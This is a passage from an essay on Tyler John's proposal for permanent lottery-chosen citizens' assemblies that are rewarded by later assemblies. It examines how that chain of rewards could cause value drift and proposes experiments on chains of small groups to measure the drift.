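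The philosopher Tyler John applies this research to very long timescales. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, he proposes a permanent assembly of citizens chosen by lottery, an idea he had earlier explored with MacAskill. He cites studies by Fishkin and others as evidence that citizens' assemblies reduce the harm partisanship does to careful deliberation. He also names value drift as one reason telling members to care about the future might not be enough.

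His remedy is to have a later assembly judge each assembly's work about 30 years after it served and decide how large a pension bonus the earlier members receive. The later assembly's own bonus depends on the assembly after that, so each generation has a reason to look further ahead.

The chain could also cause drift. John includes a proof by the economist Charlotte Siegmann that, under certain conditions, members will choose the policies they expect their successors to reward. Because John lets each assembly decide what well-being consists of, members who expect the next generation's values to move in some direction can earn more by moving that way first, whatever the reasons for or against it. This resembles social comparison, except that members adjust to the views they expect future members to hold.

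John recognises that a chain of assemblies can settle into a bad pattern, such as each assembly rewarding its predecessor regardless of merit. He expects the public to abolish an assembly that does this. That safeguard depends on a public outside the assembly whose judgment has not shifted along with the assembly's. A reflection involving everyone would have no such public.

He also tries to slow rule changes. Changes to the rules for bonuses, archives and choosing experts would need large majorities in two successive assemblies and take effect only when a third took office. This should reduce groupthink within one assembly, but the second is not fully independent of the first, because its members inherit the first assembly's scoring rules and spend part of their first year studying an earlier assembly's decisions.

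John acknowledges that it is hard to know how well the scheme would work without small-scale experiments on cooperation between generations. Researchers could run similar experiments on drift by assigning chains of small groups to different procedures and replacing a few members after each round. Every chain would discuss the same question of value for 50 rounds or more, and newcomers would record their views in private before joining, as a comparison. If the chains under one procedure kept moving in the same direction while newcomers' starting views did not change, researchers would have a direct measure of how much of that procedure's effect carries over from one round to the next.
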